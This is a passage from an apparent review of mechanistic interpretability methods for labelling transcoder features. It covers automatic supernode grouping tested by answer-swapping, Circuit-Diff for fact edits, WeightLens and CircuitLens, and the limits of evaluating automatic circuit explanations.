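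Switching off or doubling any one group left the model's top answer, 42, unchanged. The model may use many small heuristics at once, so that no single group is essential. Even so, steering gives little support to the individual labels here, unlike on the capital-city task.

### Writing prompts for a particular circuit

Birardi and Paulo replace random web text with prompts about the circuit's own subject. A language model reads the original prompt, lists its main concepts and writes four or five similar prompts with different content. For the Dallas question, one of these is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where each feature fires on these prompts and sort the features with fixed rules:

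- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts, and never on another, represents that word.
- A later-layer feature that peaks on words like "is" or "the" promotes a nearby content word, and gets a name like "Say (Austin)".
- A feature that fires diffusely across the prompts represents a relationship.
- Most remaining features represent a concept that covers several words.

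For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 39% of the graph's features into eight supernodes. These supernodes carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 30% for the human-made groups.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital, to see whether the model would answer "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". They compared this with swapping an equal number of random features from the same layers, and with swapping the most influential features. The table shows how often the new answer appeared, in percent.

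| Task | Pairs | Grouped features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Influence alone therefore doesn't explain why the swaps worked. In a separate comparison on 49 states, the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" 40 times and the human-annotated groups 38 times. Only the target's groups differed, because people had annotated only the Dallas graph.

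The swap rates are best-case figures. For each pair, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of the features for the starting item, the intermediate step and the answer, and searched for a suitable steering strength when the default failed. Some combinations included only features for the answer. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" can produce "Austin" even if the "Texas" label for the intermediate step is wrong, so a successful swap doesn't necessarily confirm that label.

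Testing features on relevant prompts avoids labels that describe only their strongest activations on unrelated text. It also helps with polysemantic features, since only the meaning that matters for the circuit is likely to appear. The rule for words like "is" and "the" identifies some output features that would otherwise look like grammar features.

A language model selects the concepts that the prompts will contain, although no language model writes the labels. If the selection leaves out a concept, no prompt will test for it. The rules also name broad concepts after a single content word, which biases the labels towards tokens.

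The method may not transfer to other kinds of circuit. Birardi and Paulo tested it on one model and only on two-step factual questions. They didn't check how much the results depend on the thresholds, and their list of function words works only for English.

### Editing a fact

With Circuit-Diff, their fact-editing method, Friedman and Song compare the attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after an edit to the model's weights, such as the one that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Each feature's change in activation is

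δ = (a_after − a_before) / max(a_after, a_before)

A feature that goes from 0 to 3 has δ = 1 and counts as having appeared. One that goes from 3 to 0 has δ = −1 and counts as having disappeared. A drop from 4 to 3 gives only δ = −0.25. The researchers rank features by the size of δ multiplied by the change in their influence on the answer.

An edit disturbs many features unrelated to the edited fact. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in a typical edited graph counted as having appeared. To filter out the unrelated ones, the researchers measure how much features change on prompts about related, unedited facts, and keep only features whose change exceeds nearly all of those changes. This reduced the features that counted as having appeared to 14.0% of the graph.

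The features that changed most for the Eiffel Tower are easy to recognise. One that disappeared fires on "Louvre Museum in Paris". The new features include one that promotes "Caesar" and "legion" and another that fires on text about rival popes in Rome and Avignon. The edit therefore changed more than the features for the two city names.

The researchers then forced the top 5% of each set of features to new values in the unedited model, for 24 edits. The features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of the most influential features. The two methods suppressed the old answer about equally well, but the most influential features did better once the researchers applied the filter to Circuit-Diff's selection.

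The selection doesn't use labels, so a misleading label can't exclude a feature. It could still pick the Michael Jordan feature that fires most strongly on "synergy" if an edit changed that feature's role. No language model writes labels in the case studies, but the reader interprets each feature from its top-activating snippets and promoted tokens, and can make the same mistakes as an explainer given that evidence.

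The method can also miss features that both answers depend on. Paris and Rome are both cities, so a "say a city" feature might hardly change. Other features may change only because of the editing method, which is probably why one feature with no readable pattern appeared in 12 of 25 edits. The transcoder also describes the edited model less well, since the share of influence it captures on the edited prompt fell by about 0.3.

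### Labels from weights

These three methods change how researchers select or group units. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to improve the labels themselves.

Their WeightLens method needs neither text snippets nor an explainer. It multiplies a transcoder feature's encoder weights by the vector of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly each token should activate the feature directly. It keeps tokens whose scores are extreme, measured by

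z = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

For Gemma 2 2B, the cutoff is 4.5. If the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a token with a score of 1 has z = 5 and becomes a candidate. WeightLens also finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate and keeps only the ones that activate the feature. The label is the resulting list of words, with different forms of the same word combined.

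The labels matched or beat labels written from text on two tests: whether texts written from the label activate the feature, and whether they activate it more strongly than random texts do. They did worse on a third test, which measures whether the feature fires mainly on text that fits the label. This suggests that the labels correctly name some of a feature's triggers but miss others that depend on context.

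WeightLens avoids errors that come from the choice of snippets and does not need a language model to write its labels, but it can describe only token-level features. It found valid tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. It leaves the rest unlabelled rather than giving them misleading labels.

Neuronpedia's text-based labels were also worse for the features without valid tokens. This is some of the most direct evidence that labels are less accurate when a feature depends on context. It doesn't prove that the explainer causes the lower accuracy, because these features may also be incoherent more often.

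### Showing the explainer what caused an activation

Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It samples 100 activations across a feature's whole range and traces each one back through the model's attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed most. It then gives the explainer only those tokens and the one on which the feature fired.

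One feature in layer 12 seems to respond to references to something already mentioned. The words it fires on seem to have little in common, but when the other tokens are hidden, what remains is often an earlier mention of the same thing, or words such as "this", "former" and "latter". An explainer that saw only the active words marked in full snippets could easily miss this pattern.

CircuitLens can also mark the output tokens that a feature contributes to. One feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

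To handle features with several meanings, the method groups snippets by the features and attention heads that caused the activation. If A and B are the sets of causes for two snippets, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two snippets have three causes each and share two of them, there are four different causes, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. Snippets about different topics can be in the same group if the model processes them in the same way. The average feature had about one group in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that some groups are only parts of a larger circuit, so a feature may have fewer meanings than groups.

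CircuitLens produced fewer labels that almost completely failed to generate activating text. It still depended on the corpus, doing better with 2.3 billion tokens of text than with 24 million, but adding tokens from WeightLens reduced this dependence.

A language model still labels each group and then merges the labels into one description. Merging can bring back the vagueness that grouping was meant to prevent. A language model also helps to score the result, so descriptions may score well because they sound plausible to a language model.

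### How much each blind spot contributes

None of these studies measures how much of an error in a circuit comes from each blind spot. Some change several things at once, and others test whether the whole account works but don't trace its mistakes to particular labels.

Li and colleagues come closest, but they studied single features. They examined cases where their trained explainer's label seemed to disagree with the existing one. They attributed 43.5% of these to a poor existing label, 27% to a real mistake by the explainer, 18% to features that fired too rarely to predict and 11% to the language model that judged the match. This breakdown is by stage of the test rather than by blind spot, so a poor existing label could name a token, ignore an output or miss a second meaning.

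*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* compares agents' explanations with known answers. Its benchmark contains 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, with descriptions of what 163 of their components do. The agents' descriptions of these components scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, depending on the language model. But the components are whole attention heads and MLPs rather than individual neurons or features, and the paper groups failures by stage, not by blind spot.

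Published accounts of natural circuits are a less certain standard for judging automatic labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examined an attention head in Pythia 160M that earlier work had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an automatic label that disagreed with the published one might have been right.

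To measure the effect of wrong labels directly, researchers could start with a circuit whose features have known roles and keep the graph and grouping prompt fixed. They could first correct only the labels of output features and count how many steps of the resulting account became right. They could then restore the original labels and repeat the test, correcting only the labels of abstract, polysemantic or dense features. They would also need to correct some of these labels together, because one wrong label may do no harm until a second one in the same supernode changes the group's name.
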